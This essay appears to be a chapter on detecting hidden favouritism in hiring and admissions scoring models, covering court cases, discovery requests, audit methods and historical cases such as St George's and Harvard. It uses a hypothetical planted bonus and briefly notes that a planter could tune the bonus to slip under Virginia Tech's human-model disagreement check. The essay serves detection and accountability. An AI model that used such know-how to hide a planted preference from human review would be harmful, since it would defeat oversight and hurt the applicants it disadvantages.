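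In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a risk score calculated by a secret method when sentencing a man to prison. The court reasoned that he could check the answers and public records used to calculate the score, and it required written warnings about the tool's limits. Checking the inputs wouldn't help much in finding a hidden preference. A rejected applicant could confirm that every fact in her file was correct without learning that the model had given someone else 25 extra points.

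The federal rules already let a judge order the disclosure of trade secrets with restrictions, so American plaintiffs may not need these analogies. The cases are more useful for showing that courts have done this without destroying a company's business.

The European Union's top court went further in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), and its ruling does apply to hiring. An Austrian mobile-phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that EU data-protection law entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A good explanation might show how far different personal data would have changed the result, but a complicated formula isn't enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a court or data-protection authority, which decides what the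 person can see.

This ruling binds courts throughout the EU, and an applicant doesn't have to suspect discrimination before asking. But the right covers only fully automated decisions with a legal or similarly serious effect. An employer can argue that a recruiter made the real decision, although the same court held in 2023 that a score can count as the decision if the company receiving it relies on it heavily.

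Even a proper explanation might not mention the Orrery Society. The applicant would probably hear that another year of experience would have raised her score, which could be true.

### *Kistler v. Eightfold* and the applicant's own file

In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, the plaintiffs are trying to get similar information for applicants through American consumer-reporting law. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports their allegation that Eightfold, a hiring-software vendor, profiles and scores applicants without adequate disclosure. Mills describes the case as a test of whether the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers such scores.

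That law was written with credit bureaus and background checks in mind. If a company counts as a consumer reporting agency, people can ask to see their files and dispute mistakes. An employer that plans to reject someone because of a report must first give them a copy. The applicant doesn't need to show discrimination, so a claim under this law avoids the main obstacle in *Mobley*.

The difficult question is whether a vendor's score is a consumer report. Eightfold's position would be stronger if it only processed what applicants gave each employer than if it collected information about them elsewhere. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in October 2024 guidance that the law can cover algorithmic hiring scores, but it withdrew the guidance in May 2025.

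If the plaintiffs win, applicants might also gain less than expected. The act doesn't require an agency to include "risk scores or predictors" when it shows people their files, and a vendor could argue that a match score is a predictor. The duty to give applicants a copy of the report before rejecting them may be more useful, because the report could include the score.

One applicant's file would reveal little about a trigger. A rejected applicant who has never heard of the Orrery Society would see her score of 62 and have nothing to compare it with. If two friends with similar résumés got their files, and only one belonged to the society, a gap between 62 and 87 would be much more informative.

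### Requests for the student-society case

Suppose a woman misses the cut-off for a graduate job, and a former employee of the vendor tells her that the Orrery Society gets a bonus because nearly all its members are men. She sues the employer and the vendor for intentional sex discrimination. If the court lets the case proceed, her lawyers could make the following requests:

| Request | Who probably has it | Likely objection | Possible answer |
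|---|---|---|---|
| Score, date, model version and cut-off for every application that year | Employer or vendor | Applicants' privacy | Replace names with codes |
| Original text of applications that mention the society, and of those scored far above a recruiter's rating | Employer | Privacy and cost | Limit the request to about 200 files and keep them confidential |
| Every change to the scoring settings, with the time and the user's name | Employer and vendor | Too broad | Start with the year before the rejection |
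| Scoring instructions and any code that adjusts the model's score | Vendor | Trade secret | Let an expert inspect them on a secure computer |
| A working copy of the model version that scored her application | Vendor | Trade secret and cost | Run it on the vendor's computers |
| Labelled training résumés that mention the society or similar clubs | Vendor | Privacy | Provide counts of labels for each club first |
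| Ordinary quality tests, and a list of any tests withheld as privileged | Vendor | Privilege | Ask for the raw data and repeat the tests |
| Messages that mention the society or discuss its members' sex | Both | Cost of searching | Search for the club's name |

The working copy is probably the most valuable item, because it would let her expert measure the bonus directly. Ten matched pairs of résumés would be enough to do this. Federal rules allow a party to "inspect, copy, test, or sample" data that the other side controls, though judges are wary of giving opponents direct access to a company's live systems. Charles River Associates' *Workday Case Shows Auditing AI Hiring Tools Is Crucial* (2025) recommends that employers and vendors run matched-pair tests themselves, as well as experiments that randomly relabel historical applications.

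Her lawyers should also write to both companies immediately and ask them to preserve the old model, its settings and its logs. Otherwise, a routine update could destroy the evidence before the first hearing. CDF Labor Law warns employers that if they don't keep data on adverse impact, a plaintiff or agency may be able to infer that it occurred. That inference would help her show a gap between groups, but it wouldn't prove that the lost model had a rule about one club.

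The settings history and messages matter most for proving intent, which test scores can't do.

### Needing evidence to get evidence

The former employee solved the plaintiff's hardest problem, which was getting enough facts for her complaint before she could make any of these requests. A federal complaint has to contain enough facts to make the claim plausible. In *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), the Supreme Court said that a plaintiff with "nothing more than conclusions" can't use discovery to look for the facts. When a trigger is hidden, most of those facts are in the records she wants to request.

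Mobley could point to a pattern of more than 100 rejections, some of which seemed to come too quickly for a human to have read his application. Someone rejected by the Orrery Society's favourite employer has only that one rejection to point to, and about 80% of applicants there were also rejected. She might also struggle to show that the bonus harmed her, because it barely changed her chances, if at all.

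A government investigation used to be another way to get evidence. Before suing under Title VII, an applicant has to file a charge with the EEOC, which can demand an employer's records while it investigates. But in September 2025, the agency told its staff to close all investigations based on disparate impact. Maatman and colleagues describe the case of Leah Cross, a former Amazon delivery driver who said that delivery quotas left too little time for bathroom breaks and that this affected women more. The EEOC closed her case, and a federal judge dismissed her lawsuit against the agency in November 2025. He suggested that she sue Amazon directly, but she would have to do so without the evidence an investigation might have gathered. The EEOC still investigates intentional discrimination, so it might investigate a hidden preference for a club chosen because its members are men, but only if somebody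 knew about the preference.

Some rules let people gather evidence before suing. A Texas state judge can order a person to testify to help someone investigate a possible claim, if the likely benefit outweighs the burden. Public employers may have to answer records requests, and Gaebler and colleagues used one to obtain applications from a Texas school district. An applicant who already suspects the society can also test that suspicion by submitting matched applications, as the iTutorGroup applicant did when she changed only her date of birth.

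A plaintiff who doesn't already suspect a hidden preference will most likely learn of it from an employee who has seen the rule or heard someone discuss it. Confidentiality agreements may discourage that employee from speaking, but since 2016 federal trade-secret law has protected people who confidentially tell a lawyer or a government official about a suspected violation of the law.

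## Admissions models

Inventing a university applicant is much harder than inventing a job applicant, because schools send official transcripts, exam boards confirm grades, and teachers sign letters of recommendation. Most universities also fill a class only once a year, so a researcher must wait a year to repeat a test. Because the number of places is nearly fixed, anyone who gets in through a hidden preference takes a place from somebody else. Many universities openly favour some groups, such as athletes or the children of former students. Those preferences may be unfair, but they count as triggered favouritism only if the university conceals them.

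### Why outsiders rarely test admissions

Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom (2020), in *Legacy and Athlete Preferences at Harvard*, dismiss a correspondence test of admissions as unfeasible because each application takes so much data and time. Such a test also carries legal risk. Sanders, Raju and Emmanuel (2025), in *Beyond unconscious bias*, describe how the British doctors Esmail and Everington applied for 23 junior hospital posts in the early 1990s with pairs of invented CVs, one under an Asian name and one under an English name. Six hospitals shortlisted only the applicant with the English name, and none shortlisted only the one with the Asian name. The police arrested the two doctors and charged them with making false applications. Prosecutors might well view a forged transcript as more serious than an invented CV.

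The closest field test of universities used emails rather than applications. Katherine Milkman, Modupe Akinola and Dolly Chugh wrote to more than 6,500 professors at 259 American universities, posing as students who wanted to discuss research before applying for a doctorate. The messages differed only in the sender's name, which suggested a man or woman who was white, Black, Hispanic, Indian or Chinese. *What Happens Before?* (2015) reports that when the student asked for a meeting in the future, professors replied significantly more often to white men than to everyone else combined. The gap was larger in better-paid disciplines and at private universities.

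The experiment measured how professors responded to messages, not how committees made admissions decisions. The professors saw no grades or references, and a busy professor may ignore a student whom the admissions committee would later accept. Each professor received only one message, so the experiment could show an average preference but not which professors had it.

### How universities use models

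Universities mostly describe their software as an aid to human readers. Bloomberg Government's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026) reports that admissions departments across the United States are using AI to read essays and review transcripts, and names Virginia Tech and the California Institute of Technology among the adopters. There seems to be no reliable count of how many universities use such tools.

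At Virginia Tech, a model and a human reader each score an applicant's essays on a twelve-point scale. If the scores differ by more than two points, another person decides, according to Shimabukuro (2026). The university expects to save at least 8,000 staff hours a year.

This arrangement would catch some hidden bonuses. The 25 points that mentioning the Orrery Society adds on a 100-point scale equal three points on this one, so if the model and the reader otherwise agreed, every essay that mentioned the society would go to a second reader. A two-point bonus would not trigger a second reading, and someone planting a preference could easily learn the rule. But the university would have both scores for every essay, so it could look for applicants whom the model rated unusually highly and run deletion tests on their essays.

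The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill uses AI to produce "data points" about essays and transcripts, and says trained human evaluators assess every application. Fortune (2025) reports that the university updated its website after the student newspaper revealed that AI was judging grammar and writing style, which angered applicants and parents. Evaluators are a weaker check on the model if they see its output before forming their own opinions.

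### Matched tests on admissions files

A university can avoid the problem of fake transcripts by altering copies of real applications and scoring them privately. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) shows how to do this for sex. A language model marks every sign of an applicant's sex or name in the documents, then produces male, female and neutral versions. The male and female versions get names taken from real applicants of the matching sex and the same country. A second pass looks for clues the first one missed. The transcripts need no editing because their text versions contain no names or explicit references to sex.

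Each set of documents then becomes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text and can be used as input to a scoring model. The comparison can show whether the model treats men and women differently, but it would not reveal a bonus for the Orrery Society, because the bonus would cancel out, as it does in name tests for hiring.

*'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (2025) varied applicants' social background instead. It used 30,000 invented profiles and about five million prompts to four open-weight models. The models favoured poorer applicants over richer ones with similar academic records, and did so more strongly when they had to explain their decisions. Many universities want to give credit for good grades earned in difficult circumstances, so this preference isn't necessarily a fault. An auditor would need to know how much credit the university intended before calling any of the preference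 excessive.

### St George's Hospital Medical School

The best-documented case of a biased admissions program began in London in the 1970s, when Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School, wrote a program to decide which applicants to interview. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* explains that he studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants and wrote rules to imitate their decisions. In 1979 the school tested the program alongside human assessors, and the two agreed 90% to 95% of the time. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial screening.

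The Commission for Racial Equality, then the British regulator for race discrimination, published its inquiry in 1988. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988) summarizes the findings. The application form didn't ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. A non-European name worsened an applicant's score by as much as 15 points, and being a woman worsened it by about three on average. As many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have been refused an interview because of their sex or race.

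The program's high agreement with human assessors, which had reassured the school, was evidence only that the program had copied them, including their prejudices. A comparison with other medical schools would have been equally misleading, because St George's looked better than Westminster Medical School, which had no such program. About 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster.

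Joe Collier, a lecturer at the school, found the bias by chance. In *A racist episode* (Collier, 2020), he recalls walking past an open office in November 1986 while an administrator, William Evans, was entering applications. Collier noticed questions about sex and ethnicity on the screen and asked Evans to enter one applicant as a white man. The score was 19. When Evans changed the applicant to a non-white woman, the score rose to 37. Higher scores were worse, and only the white man would have got an interview. The 18-point difference matches the 15 points for a non-European name plus the three for being a woman.

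Evans had raised the problem internally in 1984, but his manager told him to keep it confidential. A senior committee had also reviewed the program and seen nothing wrong. Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported it to the Commission, which found the school guilty of discrimination but chose not to issue a formal notice against it. The school later offered places to three applicants it had rejected.

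### Why the penalty was easier to find

Collier needed only one application to find the penalty because it applied to every woman and every applicant with a non-European name. To find a bonus for listing the Orrery Society, he would have had to think of adding the club to the application, and nothing on the screen would have suggested it.

A comparison of interview rates could also have revealed the penalty. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 applicants had non-European names, a quarter of each group deserved an interview, and applicants with non-European names lost half of the 60 lost interviews. They would get 70 interviews instead of 100. If the school still interviewed 500 people, the rates would be 17.5% for this group and 26.9% for everyone else. The impact ratio would be 0.65 and z would be about 3.9, so one year of data would be enough to detect the penalty.

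These group sizes are invented, because nobody had recorded applicants' ethnicity. The Commission recommended adding a question about it to the national application form.

### What Harvard's records showed

Full records let an analyst measure a preference without submitting test applications. In 2014 a campaign group, Students for Fair Admissions, sued Harvard, alleging that it discriminated against Asian American applicants. The lawsuit gave each side's economist detailed data on six years of applicants. Arcidiacono was the plaintiffs' expert, and his later paper with Kinsler and Ransom uses only figures that the court made public.

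The records covered 166,727 domestic applications and included grades, test scores, family background and Harvard's own ratings. They also identified recruited athletes, legacies (the children of alumni), children of faculty and staff, and applicants on the "dean's interest list", which includes relatives of donors and potential donors to Harvard.

Arcidiacono and colleagues estimated how much each status helped an applicant with otherwise identical characteristics. In their model, a status adds a fixed amount b to the log-odds of admission:

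new log-odds = ln[p / (1 − p)] + b

Here p is the applicant's chance of admission without the status. For a white applicant with a 10% chance, the first term is −2.20. Being a legacy adds 2.14, which raises the chance to 49%. If the starting chance were 0.1%, the same bonus would raise it to only about 0.8%. As with the Orrery Society bonus, the effect depends on the applicant's starting chance.

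| Group | Actual admission rate for white applicants | Estimated chance for a white applicant who would otherwise have a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with no special status | 4.9% | 10% |
| Legacies | 34.1% | 49% |
| Dean's interest list | 42.0% | 75% |
| Children of faculty and staff | 45.8% | 57% |
| Recruited athletes | 87.9% | Almost certain |

The athlete figure comes from a separate model, in which an applicant with a 1% chance of admission would have a 98% chance as a recruited athlete. Only about a quarter of the white applicants Harvard admitted from the four groups would have got in without their special status.

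These estimates assume that the data include every difference between the groups that mattered to Harvard. The advantages are so large that a missing difference is unlikely to explain all of them. Even in the model that leaves out Harvard's internal ratings, being a legacy multiplies the odds of admission by more than 5.5.

Because the number of places is fixed, the researchers also had to work out who would gain if Harvard dropped a preference. They removed the legacy bonus, then raised everyone's log-odds of admission by the same amount until the model admitted the original number of people. This reduced the number of white students admitted over six years from 4,802 to 4,598 and increased the number of Asian Americans from 2,358 to 2,458.

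The dean's list is the closest match to triggered favoritism. The published figures imply that about 1.5% of applicants were on it, and being on it greatly improved their chances. A copy of the application form wouldn't show who was on the list, so an outsider could not have tested its effect with matched applications. The economists could measure the effect because Harvard had recorded list membership in its own column. Without that column, they would have seen some surprising admissions but might not have known what those applicants had in common. The trial exhibits also included emails about admitting donors' children, which are better evidence of motive than any regression.

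### Two experts, two answers

Access to Harvard's full admissions records did not settle whether the university was biased against Asian American applicants. In Arcidiacono's preferred model, being Asian American rather than white reduced an applicant's chance of admission by about one percentage point, when the overall rate for Asian Americans was around 5%. Harvard's expert, David Card, found no evidence of bias in the same records.

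Much of the disagreement concerned the "personal rating", a score that Harvard's staff gave for qualities such as leadership. Among applicants without special status, 21.3% of white applicants and 17.6% of Asian Americans received one of the top two grades. Asian Americans did better on the academic rating, by 60.2% to 45.3%.

Arcidiacono left the personal rating out because he thought it was biased. If race lowers the rating and a lower rating reduces the chance of admission, a model that adjusts for the rating will hide part of the discrimination. Card (2018), in *Rebuttal Report of David Card, Ph.D*, replied that the rating reflects essays and recommendation letters that the data doesn't fully capture, so leaving it out could make a real difference between applicants look like bias. He also accused Arcidiacono of inconsistency for treating unexplained gaps in favour of Asian Americans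 on other ratings as signs of merit, but an unexplained gap against them on the personal rating as bias.

Card also included parents' occupations, intended careers and staff interviews, and kept athletes and legacies in the analysis. He modelled each year separately because applicants compete only with others in the same year. Arcidiacono pooled the years and excluded both groups, arguing that Harvard judged them differently. Some of the penalty remained in his model even when he added the personal rating.

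Other economists filed briefs on both sides. The *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors of Economics* (2020) supported Card, arguing that excluding the personal rating made omitted-variable bias more likely. The trial judge ruled for Harvard on all counts in 2019 (Harvard University, *District Court Ruling*).

Card's objection about missing information is reasonable, but adjusting for a subjective rating is risky when the suspected favoritism may have affected it. Arcidiacono and colleagues report that legacies also received higher personal ratings than their other characteristics would predict. So an auditor looking for the Orrery bonus should not adjust for any score that the suspected model, or anyone who might have planted the preference, could have influenced.

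### The Illinois clout list

The University of Illinois kept its favoured applicants on a list called "Category I", which named those whom politicians, alumni and other well-connected people had asked about. According to the University of Illinois (2009), the list had about 160 names in 2009, or 0.6% of the 26,000 applicants for 7,000 places.

The Chicago Tribune exposed the list in 2009 after obtaining university records. It reported that the university had admitted about 77% of the applicants on the list, compared with 69% of all applicants. Even an analyst who knew every name on the list would have found about 13 extra admissions, a z-score of only about 2.2. But the raw gap understates the favoritism, because the listed students had weaker academic records on average.

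The emails were much stronger evidence. The National Association of Scholars' *Taking Clout Out* describes one in which the university's president relayed the governor's wish to see a relative of the political fundraiser Tony Rezko admitted. The president initially said the numbers suggested a small problem that did not corrupt the system. A state commission then found that a "shadow admissions process" had existed for years. In September, the University of Illinois Board of Trustees' *Approve Resolution Concerning Admissions Reforms* (2009) ordered administrators to abolish Category I.

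A correspondence test could not have found this preference, because no politician would have asked about an invented applicant. People made these decisions, but a screening model could apply the same preference if someone gave it the list. The Tribune could use public-records law because Illinois is a state university. At a private university, a reporter would probably need a leak or the records from a lawsuit.

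### Education law

In June 2023 the Supreme Court held that the race-conscious admissions programs at Harvard and the University of North Carolina violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection and Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination by institutions that receive federal money. The Court did not have to decide between Card's model and Arcidiacono's, because Harvard openly considered race. *Racial Stereotypes About Asian Americans and the Challenge to Race-Conscious Admissions* criticizes the ruling for accepting what it calls myths about Asian Americans.

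Universities may still consider an essay about how race has affected an applicant's life, if the essay shows something about her character or abilities. But the Court warned that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly". A university that gave a bonus to a club because of its members' race would therefore take a serious legal risk.

Federal law gives applicants less protection against unintended effects than it gives job seekers. Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), private individuals cannot sue under Title VI's disparate-impact rules, so enforcement depends on federal agencies. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its own version of those rules. The Education Department has separate regulations, but the 2025 executive order against disparate-impact liability called for repealing or amending such rules across federal agencies. In Britain, the Equality Act 2010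 still bans universities from using neutral-looking rules that put a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage.

Sex discrimination falls under a different American law, Title IX, which doesn't cover undergraduate admissions at private colleges. If a private college gave members of the Orrery Society a bonus because nearly all of them were men, a woman rejected as an undergraduate would probably have no Title IX claim. At a public university or in a graduate program, she might have one.

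At least five states restrict legacy preferences. The laws in Colorado, Virginia and Illinois cover public universities, California's covers private ones, and Maryland's covers both. A ban can turn an open preference into a hidden one if the university uses a model trained on admissions decisions from before the ban. Removing the question about alumni parents may not be enough, because an essay can reveal the same information, for example by mentioning a mother's class reunion. The university already knows which cue to test, so it could easily check for the preference by adding such a line to copies of old essays and comparing the model's scores.

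In August 2025 President Trump also ordered the Education Department to gather more admissions data, and the department created a survey called the Admissions and Consumer Transparency Supplement. It collects figures from selective four-year colleges on applicants, admitted students and enrolled students by race and sex, along with grades, test scores and family income. Several states have sued to stop it. The figures could show a large gap between groups with similar grades, but they are totals and don't include essays or lists of activities.
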